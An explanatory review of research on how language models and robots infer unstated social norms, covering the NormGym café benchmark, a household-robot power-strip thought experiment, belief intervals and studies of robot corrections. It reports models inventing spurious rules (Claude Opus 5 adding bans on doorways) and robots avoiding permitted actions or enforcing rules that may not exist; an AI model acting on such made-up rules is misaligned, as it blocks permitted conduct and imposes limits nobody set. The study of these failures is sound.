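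In NormAct, the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested usually failed to follow familiar norms that the instructions left out, but followed them in 63.8 percent of trials when the instructions stated them. One planner, Gemini 3 Pro, improved from 21.6 to 67.1 percent when the researchers described the relevant people and objects in words without mentioning any rule. Giving it general norms from a large database raised its rate only to 24.5 percent. Its main difficulty was apparently picking out the details that mattered.

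Neither test shows whether a model can learn a rule that holds only in one place. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests this in group chats. A model reads a conversation whose participants demonstrate an unstated local norm, then has to adapt to it. Li and colleagues built NormGym to study the same ability in a community where the newcomer moves around, makes mistakes and sees others make them. They made the norms arbitrary, like the taboo on harmless berries in earlier simulations, so that a model could not recall the right answer.

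### A café with an unstated rule

The newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid of squares. It has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. A language model controls the newcomer, and scripts control the other five to nine agents. Every agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group.

One hidden norm applies throughout. Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking it, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step, and the offender loses 20 points, as much as the whole errand earns. The 50 norms belong to four families:

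- Access norms limit where agents may go. Under one of them, everyone has to leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when an agent may act. For example, an agent that has just moved may have to wait a turn before moving again.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter. In one, the queue goes one step to the left and then straight back from the counter.
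- Allocation norms divide up doors, seats or space. In one, orange shirts leave through the left door, green through the bottom door and blue through the right door.

The model, acting as the newcomer, has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it receives a picture of the café and a written list of everyone's positions, then chooses to move one square or wait. It also writes its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. When it finishes an errand, it returns with a new one and keeps its memory. One scripted agent always ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe both violations and compliance.

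After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the model's last guess and give it to the model for the tests. Three tests take place in the same café with new starting positions and errands, and three in a different layout, such as a library or a bank. Joint success requires completing the errand without any violations. The shortest route breaks the norm in every test, so an agent that ignores the norm always fails, as does one that stands still to avoid violations.

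### How often the newcomers succeeded

The table gives joint success in percent. All columns except the last refer to the familiar café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
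| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt per norm (25 norms) | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm. It could usually follow a norm it knew, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The difference was largest for queues. Four of the queue norms start the same way, with one step to the right and one step back from the counter, so a newcomer who has seen only a short queue can't tell them apart. Scores fell only a little in new layouts, which suggests that what the two better models had learned mostly didn't depend on particular squares in the café.

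The order of the top two models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each model had one learning period per norm, and its three café tests for that norm all used the same guess. The 11-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore based on 50 learning periods per model, and some of it could be luck.

Four smaller models with publicly available weights did far worse, reaching at most 3.3 percent in the café. A conventional system that learned by trial and error also did far worse, although it practiced for a million steps under each norm. Its two versions reached 8.0 and 12.7 percent. Without penalties, they finished nearly every errand in the café but mostly ignored the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting and never moved in about a fifth of the tests.

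The human result can't show whether Claude Opus 5 does better or worse than an ordinary person, because the researchers kept only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and the best of four attempts is usually much better than a typical one. At least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms, or 88 percent. An average success rate of 41 percent would produce that result if every norm were equally hard, and so would an average of 88 percent if people always succeeded on 22 norms and never on the other three. The result also fits any average in between. Li and colleagues wanted the human results only to confirm that the tasks were solvable.

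The tested models are also no longer the newest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and three Gemini 4 models, all released between 9 and 18 November. Li and colleagues tested none of these, nor the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models could do considerably better, but these scores can't be used to estimate how much.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

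To find out what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each stated guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then leveled off, although the agents kept breaking the norm and seeing red marks.

The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The last result is the study's most important one for learning from a demonstration, because a demonstration is normally an act of compliance. The woman with the stick, for example, pushed the object her way, and nobody rebuked or praised her.

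In an extreme example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Such a rule would leave hardly anywhere to walk in a crowded café of 11 by 15 squares. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none drew a red mark. The model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a red mark for one of its own moves.

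Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so one of those unpunished moves should have been enough to rule out any norm that would have forbidden it. Perhaps the model allowed for lax enforcement, but even if only one violation in 20 drew a sanction, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000.

The researchers' setup probably explains part of the difference between the three kinds of evidence. The newcomer's memory contains its last ten steps, plus up to five older steps at which it received a sanction. The memory records where the other agents were, but not whether they had red marks. Those marks appear only in the current picture, whereas the prompt states in words any mark on the newcomer. The model can therefore keep a record of someone else's violation only by writing it into its reasoning or its guess. The memory also never held all 173 counterexamples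 at once. They came at about three per step, so it covered roughly 30 at a time, which is still a lot of evidence to overlook.

The averages also don't compare the three kinds of evidence fairly. A newcomer that breaks the norm has usually guessed wrong, so its guess has plenty of room to improve, whereas other agents break the norm whether or not the newcomer has already worked it out. Others comply at almost every step, so the average gain from watching compliance has to be small. Even if the model learns everything that way, its guess can rise by at most six points over 200 steps, or 0.03 per step. A fairer comparison would give the model the same written record of all three kinds of evidence and then remove one kind at a time.

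People seem to have used the evidence differently. Most participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own violations. But they reported this afterward, and they may not have known exactly what had helped them.

### Other people's habits and the models' own inventions

A newcomer that copied everyone else could do quite well without understanding that there was a norm. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the other agents a habit that had nothing to do with the norm. They used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every test. For example, the other agents all left by the same door when the norm was about how to move, and paused after every step when it was about doors or seats.

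GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it succeeded in every test on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the other two, each of which forbade leaving by a particular door. In one of these cases the habit still misled it, because it interpreted the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door. Some of the decline could also be chance, because the researchers had picked norms with perfect scores, which could only stay the same or fall when tested again.

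This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the test can't show why GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mistake the habit for a norm. All the other agents followed the habit, so the newcomer could find out whether breaking it was allowed only by breaking it itself. A learner that paid close attention to compliance might reasonably have concluded that the café had two norms. GPT-5.6 Sol may have avoided this mistake because it understands the difference between a habit and a norm, or because it learns so little from what others do.

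The models also proposed rules that no agent's behavior supported. Li and colleagues broke each final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them, so it also graded its own answers. Claude Opus 5, the most successful newcomer, often listed four or more rules for a café that had one. The classifier judged 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's rules to be spurious, meaning the real norm neither stated nor implied them, and another 29 percent only repeated the instructions. Claude Opus 5 correctly described the queue that goes one step left and then straight back, but it added a prescribed route to the exit and a ban on standing in several areas, including the doorways.

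These are overgeneralizations, like a child's rule about a snail shell. NormGym penalizes them only indirectly, because an agent that needlessly keeps out of doorways still succeeds if it finishes its errand in time. A model can therefore score well even if it has inferred many false rules. Comparing scores doesn't reveal these errors, which would matter more if the agents could also correct each other.

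### Training a model to judge others

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing ability to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. In one version, the model practiced choosing actions that the norm allowed. In a second, it judged whether another agent's move broke the norm, with the red mark hidden. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had the model pick the right norm from a list.

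The untrained model never succeeded on the 17 new norms. With the combined training, it succeeded in 7 of 51 tests (13.7 percent). Training by picking from a list gave 3.9 percent, practicing actions 2.0 percent, and practicing judgments 0 percent. The combination seems to help, but it beat the next best version by only five tests.

After the combined training, the model judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6 percent of the time on norms it had not trained on, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet when it was a newcomer in the café, watching others still hardly changed its stated guess, possibly because the training rewarded correct actions and judgments but never correct guesses. A larger model might also have carried over more of what it learned, since this one struggled even to finish its errands.

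### Why the children's results don't rank above or below these

About half of the three-year-olds who watched one deliberate action went on to correct a puppet, without having seen anyone sanctioned. The language models saw hundreds of actions, with every violation marked, and the best model still failed nearly half its tests. These results don't show that small children are much better at learning norms, because the two studies count opposite things as success.

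The experiments with children measure how readily someone infers a norm, while NormGym measures whether the inferred norm is correct. A learner that infers norms everywhere could therefore do very well in the experiments but badly on NormGym. For example, there was no norm about the snail shell, so the children who protested had inferred a rule that was spurious by NormGym's standards. A child who said nothing because she saw no reason for a rule would have been right.

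The models were also told that a social norm might apply and asked to infer the one the group was following. The prompt therefore largely supplied the prior assumption that the children had to bring themselves.

In other ways the children's task was easier. If there is a rule about the stick, the obvious guess is that one should do what the woman did, and the child can immediately check whether Max follows it. Someone who sees an agent in an orange shirt leave by the left door has to consider whether the rule is about the door, the shirt, the route or the timing, and no single observation could settle which. Three-year-olds might make little progress on that problem in 200 steps.

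The learners also differed in what they could do with a norm. A child could object to Max, but the newcomer in the café could only move or wait. The newcomer's success therefore shows that it can follow a norm, but not that it would enforce one on others. A child who stayed silent may have been shy, whereas an agent that does nothing in NormGym fails.

Researchers could compare models with children more closely by running the café without any norm and seeing how often a model still reports one, preferably without telling it to look. They could also show a model the woman's single push, then Max's different method, and ask only what it would like to say to him. If it told him that he was doing it wrong, it would be inferring a norm from a single action, as the children did. The researchers could then vary the "Oops!" and the trash bag to see whether the same cues mattered.

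## How a robot should hold and act on a norm seen once

A child who tells Max "Not like this!" seems to believe that there is a rule, that people should follow it, and that it is worth correcting someone who doesn't. A robot can decide these separately. That is safer, because a rule that probably doesn't exist can still be worth following but is rarely worth scolding someone over.

### One belief, different decisions

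Suppose a household robot sees a grandmother switch off the kitchen power strip before bed. The family may have a rule that the strip must be off overnight. The robot gives this rule a probability of 54%, as did the child who started out 60% sure of a norm and then saw one push. All the costs below are invented.

The robot usually charges itself from that strip. Charging in the hall instead would be inconvenient, a loss of 1 whether or not there is a rule. Using the strip is a loss of 10 if the rule is real and 0 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the rule is real, the average loss from using the strip is 10p, so the robot should move to the hall whenever p is above 10%. At 54%, the average loss from staying in the kitchen would be 5.4.

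At midnight, the grandson switches the strip back on to charge his phone. If the robot corrects him, it gains 2 when the rule is real and loses 8 when it isn't, because it will have told him off for nothing. The robot should therefore speak only if 2p is greater than 8(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rule is real. This requires p to be above 80%. At 54%, the robot would lose 2.6 on average by correcting him.

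The robot could also decide that it has a duty to switch the strip off itself. If it is wrong, it may ruin the stew that someone left in the slow cooker, which costs 20. If it does have the duty and does nothing, that costs 10. It should act only if 10p is greater than 20(1 − p), or above about 67%. Even that is generous, because the family could have a rule about the strip without wanting the robot to enforce it with the switch. (The Baxter robot avoided this problem because its rules could only forbid actions.)

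At 54%, the robot should charge in the hall, say nothing to the grandson and leave the switch alone. If the penalty for a mistaken correction were only 2, the threshold would fall to 50% and the robot should speak up. But unlike a child correcting a puppet, a robot goes on living with the people it corrects and might repeat the same mistake every night.

A robot can also ask questions. In CRAFT, the system that learns where a household wants things put, the robot asks when it estimates a 25% to 75% chance that its best option is acceptable. If it has no questions left, it acts only if that chance is above 50%. Zhang and colleagues penalized each question by half a point and each wrong action by a full point. In unfamiliar situations, robots that could ask up to three questions per site asked only 1.65 on average, and their wrong actions fell modestly, from 12.4 to 11.1 per 100 jobs.

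### Recording how little the robot has seen

The figure of 54% doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Here it comes mostly from what the robot assumed beforehand. A robot that had observed the family for a year and found conflicting evidence might reach the same figure, but it should revise it much more slowly.

Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence, keeps this information by letting a learner leave some of its confidence uncommitted. The learner distributes a total weight of 1 among "there is a rule", "there is no rule" and "it could be either". Its belief in the rule is the weight that supports the rule specifically. The rule's plausibility is 1 minus the belief that there is no rule, so it includes the uncommitted weight:

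Pl(rule) = 1 − Bel(no rule)

A robot with no evidence has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, written as the interval [0, 1]. A robot with overwhelming evidence that the chance is exactly even has the interval [0.5, 0.5]. An ordinary probability of 50% could describe either robot.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, used these intervals to represent norms. Each norm in their system names a context and an action, says whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or permissible there, and has its own interval. In one of their examples, a ban on talking in a library has the interval [0.3, 0.6]. Each new observation changes both ends of the interval:

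new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the observation

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. An observation that clearly supports the norm has a belief and plausibility of 1, and one that clearly contradicts it has 0 for both. The table shows what happens to the rule about the power strip if each observation gets an invented weight of 0.2.

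| What the robot has seen | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One night with the strip off | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One night off, then one night on | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Five nights off | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ten nights off | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Ten nights, alternately off and on | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The interval gets a fifth narrower each night, whatever the robot sees. Its width therefore reflects how much the robot has observed, and its position reflects how far the evidence supports the norm. After ten nights of mixed evidence, the interval is narrow, and the robot has good evidence that the household doesn't consistently switch off the strip.

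A cautious robot could compare the lower end of the interval with each threshold. It would need one night before charging in the hall, five consistent nights before switching the strip off itself, and eight before correcting anyone. It couldn't sensibly use the upper end to decide what to obey, because every rule it could imagine starts with a plausibility of 1.

Sarathy and colleagues' method needs no prior, which they count as an advantage, but somebody still has to choose p₂, and that choice has an effect similar to choosing a prior. With a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.2, one night would raise the belief only to 0.05, and the cautious robot would keep using the strip.

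A more serious problem is deciding what counts as support. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a learner can treat a person being quiet in a library as endorsing a duty to be quiet, but that person may have nobody to talk to. If the robot counts the grandmother's action as support for a duty, it has already inferred what people ought to do from what one person did, and the interval won't reflect any doubt about that inference. Watching someone do something is much better evidence that people *may* do it than that they must.

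### Evidence from the wrong room

This difficulty did not arise in the experiment, because the simulated agents learned only what people may do, and learned it from survey answers. Online participants had looked at photographs of a library and a boardroom and said whether people could talk, walk, read and so on in each. The agents processed these answers one by one as they "moved" from the library into the boardroom.

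One agent always knew which room it was in. For the ten norms on which it had data, its final intervals were between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, whether or not participants agreed. Each interval included the share of participants who said yes. For example, 42% of participants said that people may talk in the library, and the agent's interval was [0.27, 0.64]. For the two norms on which it had no data, the interval stayed at [0, 1].

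Near the boardroom door, the second agent was unsure which room it was in, so it counted some answers toward both rooms. Everyone had said that talking was fine in the boardroom, and the agent's interval for talking in the library became [0.57, 0.78], which was narrower than the first agent's but missed the true figure of 42%. By the published figures, six of its ten intervals missed the true value, a few only slightly. It also produced an interval of [0.29, 0.89] for drinking in the library, although no participant had said anything about drinking there. A robot's interval can therefore be narrow merely because the robot has counted a lot of evidence, some of which belongs to another room.

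### A Pepper robot that was certain after one answer

Ayub and Wagner (2020) implemented this way of representing norms on a real robot in *What am I allowed to do here?* They drove Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, through ten places at Penn State University: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each stop, the robot looked around, guessed what kind of place it was in and asked a person to confirm. It was right in four of the five places of a kind it had not seen before, and in four of the five places of a kind it had already seen.

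Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking loudly, moving around or taking pictures, were allowed there. The experimenter typed the answers, and three questions took about ten seconds. Pepper learned, for instance, that it could talk loudly in a kitchen and must not take pictures in a bathroom.

The robot used intervals but recorded almost none of its ignorance. A single "yes" set the interval to [1, 1] and a single "no" set it to [0, 0], as if later answers could not change it. In the first library, the experimenter said that Pepper could not talk quietly, and in the second that it could. The interval changed from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5], so the robot became less certain as it gained evidence. With the weights from the power strip example, the interval would have changed from [0, 1] to [0, 0.8] after the first answer and to [0.2, 0.84] after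 the second.

The published results suggest that Pepper should not have treated every first answer as final. It learned 24 norms, 18 with no uncertainty and six with an interval half a point wide, which it got only when two answers conflicted. Those six norms required at least two questions each and the other 18 at least one, which adds up to the maximum of 30 questions. So all 18 certain norms came from a single answer, and whenever Pepper got a second answer about a norm, it contradicted the first. These results are weak evidence about real libraries and kitchens, because the experimenter based the answers on earlier studies and may have included the disagreements on purpose.

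*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) offers a partial defense, arguing that direct instruction leaves little ambiguity, so the intervals shrink toward ordinary probabilities. A "no" is clear, but Pepper can be sure of what the person said without being sure that the person is right or that the next library has the same rule. The format that Sarathy and colleagues devised can represent this doubt because it weights each source by its reliability.

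Ayub and Wagner left to future work the question of how Pepper should act on its norms. Their test therefore shows that a robot can collect norms by asking, but not that it would then behave well.

### Three mistakes over one power strip

Suppose first that there is no rule, and the grandmother switched off the strip because it was buzzing. A robot that only complies will charge in the hall for no reason, and the family may never notice. A robot that also enforces the supposed rule will scold the grandson, and one that takes on the duty will spoil the stew. Separate thresholds for these three responses limit the harm from the false belief while the robot has little evidence, though they don't prevent the belief.

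It also helps if the robot remembers more than the rule. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, recommends that robots store what they observed, what someone did about it and what happened as a result, so they can check later whether the same conditions hold. For example, a fix for a connector that jammed because of high resistance won't help if the connector is misaligned. If the robot has stored the buzzing along with the switch, it has a reason to reconsider once the family buys a new strip.

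Now suppose that the kitchen power strip is old and overheats, so the family really does switch it off every night. The robot extends the rule to the strip in the bedroom, which powers the grandfather's breathing machine. Seeing the rule followed on more nights in the kitchen makes things worse, because the robot becomes surer of the rule without learning anything about the bedroom.

People's judgments suggest that robots should be slow to apply norms learned in one place to another. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, asked people what they could do in eight everyday scenes and collected the seven most common answers for each. Only five of the 56 permitted actions appeared in more than one scene. Other participants then accepted 97.2% of the actions from the scene they were judging, but only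 66.1% of those from other scenes. In the library, the figures were 99% and 43%.

The robot could also learn the right rule but apply it to the wrong people. Perhaps whoever goes to bed last has to switch off the strip, and that is usually the grandmother. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, write norms for roles, such as "buyer", and separately specify which people or robots have each role. If the robot has stored the grandmother's name instead of the role, it will expect nobody to switch off the strip when she is away. If it has assigned the role to everyone, it will object when the grandson goes to bed before his sister and leaves the strip on for her. Tomic and colleagues take the assignment of roles as given, but a robot that has seen one demonstration has to guess it.

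The third mistake, following a rule that doesn't exist, can last longest. The robot's caution removes the most direct test of the rule, because it charges in the hall every night and nobody ever sees it use the strip and tells it that this is fine. The language model in NormGym that treated a false distance rule as real could at least have learned from other people's unpunished moves, though it did not use them.

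CRAFT has the same difficulty. The robot gets a verdict only on actions it completes. When someone objects to an action that was once acceptable, an optional part of the system deletes the old approvals recorded under the same perceived conditions. It has no similar way to remove old objections, and a robot that avoids whatever people once objected to will seldom get the approval that would correct it, unless it asks. The robot is also sometimes too cautious. In unfamiliar situations, the version that couldn't ask held off in 6.8 of 36 jobs on average. Judging by its published score, a system with the true rule would have held off in about five, so the robot missed an acceptable action in roughly two or more jobs.

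It would be even worse if the robot switched the strip off itself. The strip would then be off every morning, and if the robot counted those mornings as evidence, it would conclude that the family always follows the rule. The robot should leave its own actions out of the count.

Seeing other people act differently can help, but it may not be enough to change what the robot does. Suppose the grandson charges his phone on the strip and nobody minds. Suppose also that this lowers the robot's estimate from 54% to 11%, as one person's different method did for the child in the earlier calculation. The robot should certainly not correct him, but 11% is still above the 10% threshold, so it should go on charging in the hall. Because complying is so easy, the robot has little reason on any given night to find out whether it needs to.

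Over many nights, the robot does have a reason to ask. If it is 54% confident in the norm, there is a 46% chance that it is losing 1 unit of value a night by avoiding the kitchen unnecessarily, so a reliable answer would save it 0.46 units a night on average. Even if the question caused 3 units of annoyance, the expected savings would exceed that within a week. A robot that compares only tonight's losses will miss this benefit and may avoid the kitchen for years.

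### How people take correction from a robot

Once the robot is sure enough to correct someone, it still has to choose how to word the correction. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, tested different wordings with 200 online participants, nearly all from North America. In short videos, two people work with a robot on a circuit-building project. When one of them leaves the room, the other asks the robot to do something improper, such as tampering with a code used for pay, cheating on the task, bullying the absent colleague or playing a prank on him. The robot replies in one of four ways: bluntly, in a formal and apologetic tone, in a chummy tone, or with a vague hint. Each participant saw four of the 16 combinations of request and reply and rated them on seven-point scales.

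| The robot's reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with apologies or appeals to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Informal and chummy | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague hint | 4.05 | 5.14 |

The results largely repeat those of an earlier experiment with 31 university students. Participants found hints less effective and less appropriate than a formal reply, although a hint commits the robot to less and might therefore seem the safest way to correct someone. One participant complained of not knowing whether the robot had said yes or no. Hinting may therefore reduce what the robot gains from a justified correction without making people much less annoyed with it.

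Participants also thought the robot was, if anything, too gentle. On a scale where 4 meant the tone fit the request, even the blunt reply averaged 3.75. The replies came closest to fitting when the request was for a prank, the mildest of the four offenses.

None of this justifies correcting the grandson at 54%. In the videos, the person asked the robot itself to take part in something most participants considered wrong, so the robot had to answer. The participants also watched the correction rather than receiving it, and the robot was never wrong about whether a rule existed. The figure of 8 for a mistaken correction is therefore still a guess.

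When Mott and colleagues asked participants what else they would want to know, about 65 wrote about how the robot would account for the severity of the offense and the context. About 20 mentioned the data it collected or who would see it. Some asked whether it would report people to a supervisor or had any authority over the team. These concerns could matter more at home, where a robot that notices who charges a phone at midnight may seem to be spying for the grandmother.

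Authority also matters in public. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues write that getting people to accept instructions and admonishments is a challenge for real-world robots. They modeled their robot on human security guards, whom visitors expect to manage queues. A grandson has no such reason to expect the household robot to police the kitchen, and if it isn't sure about the power strip, it can ask his grandmother in the morning.
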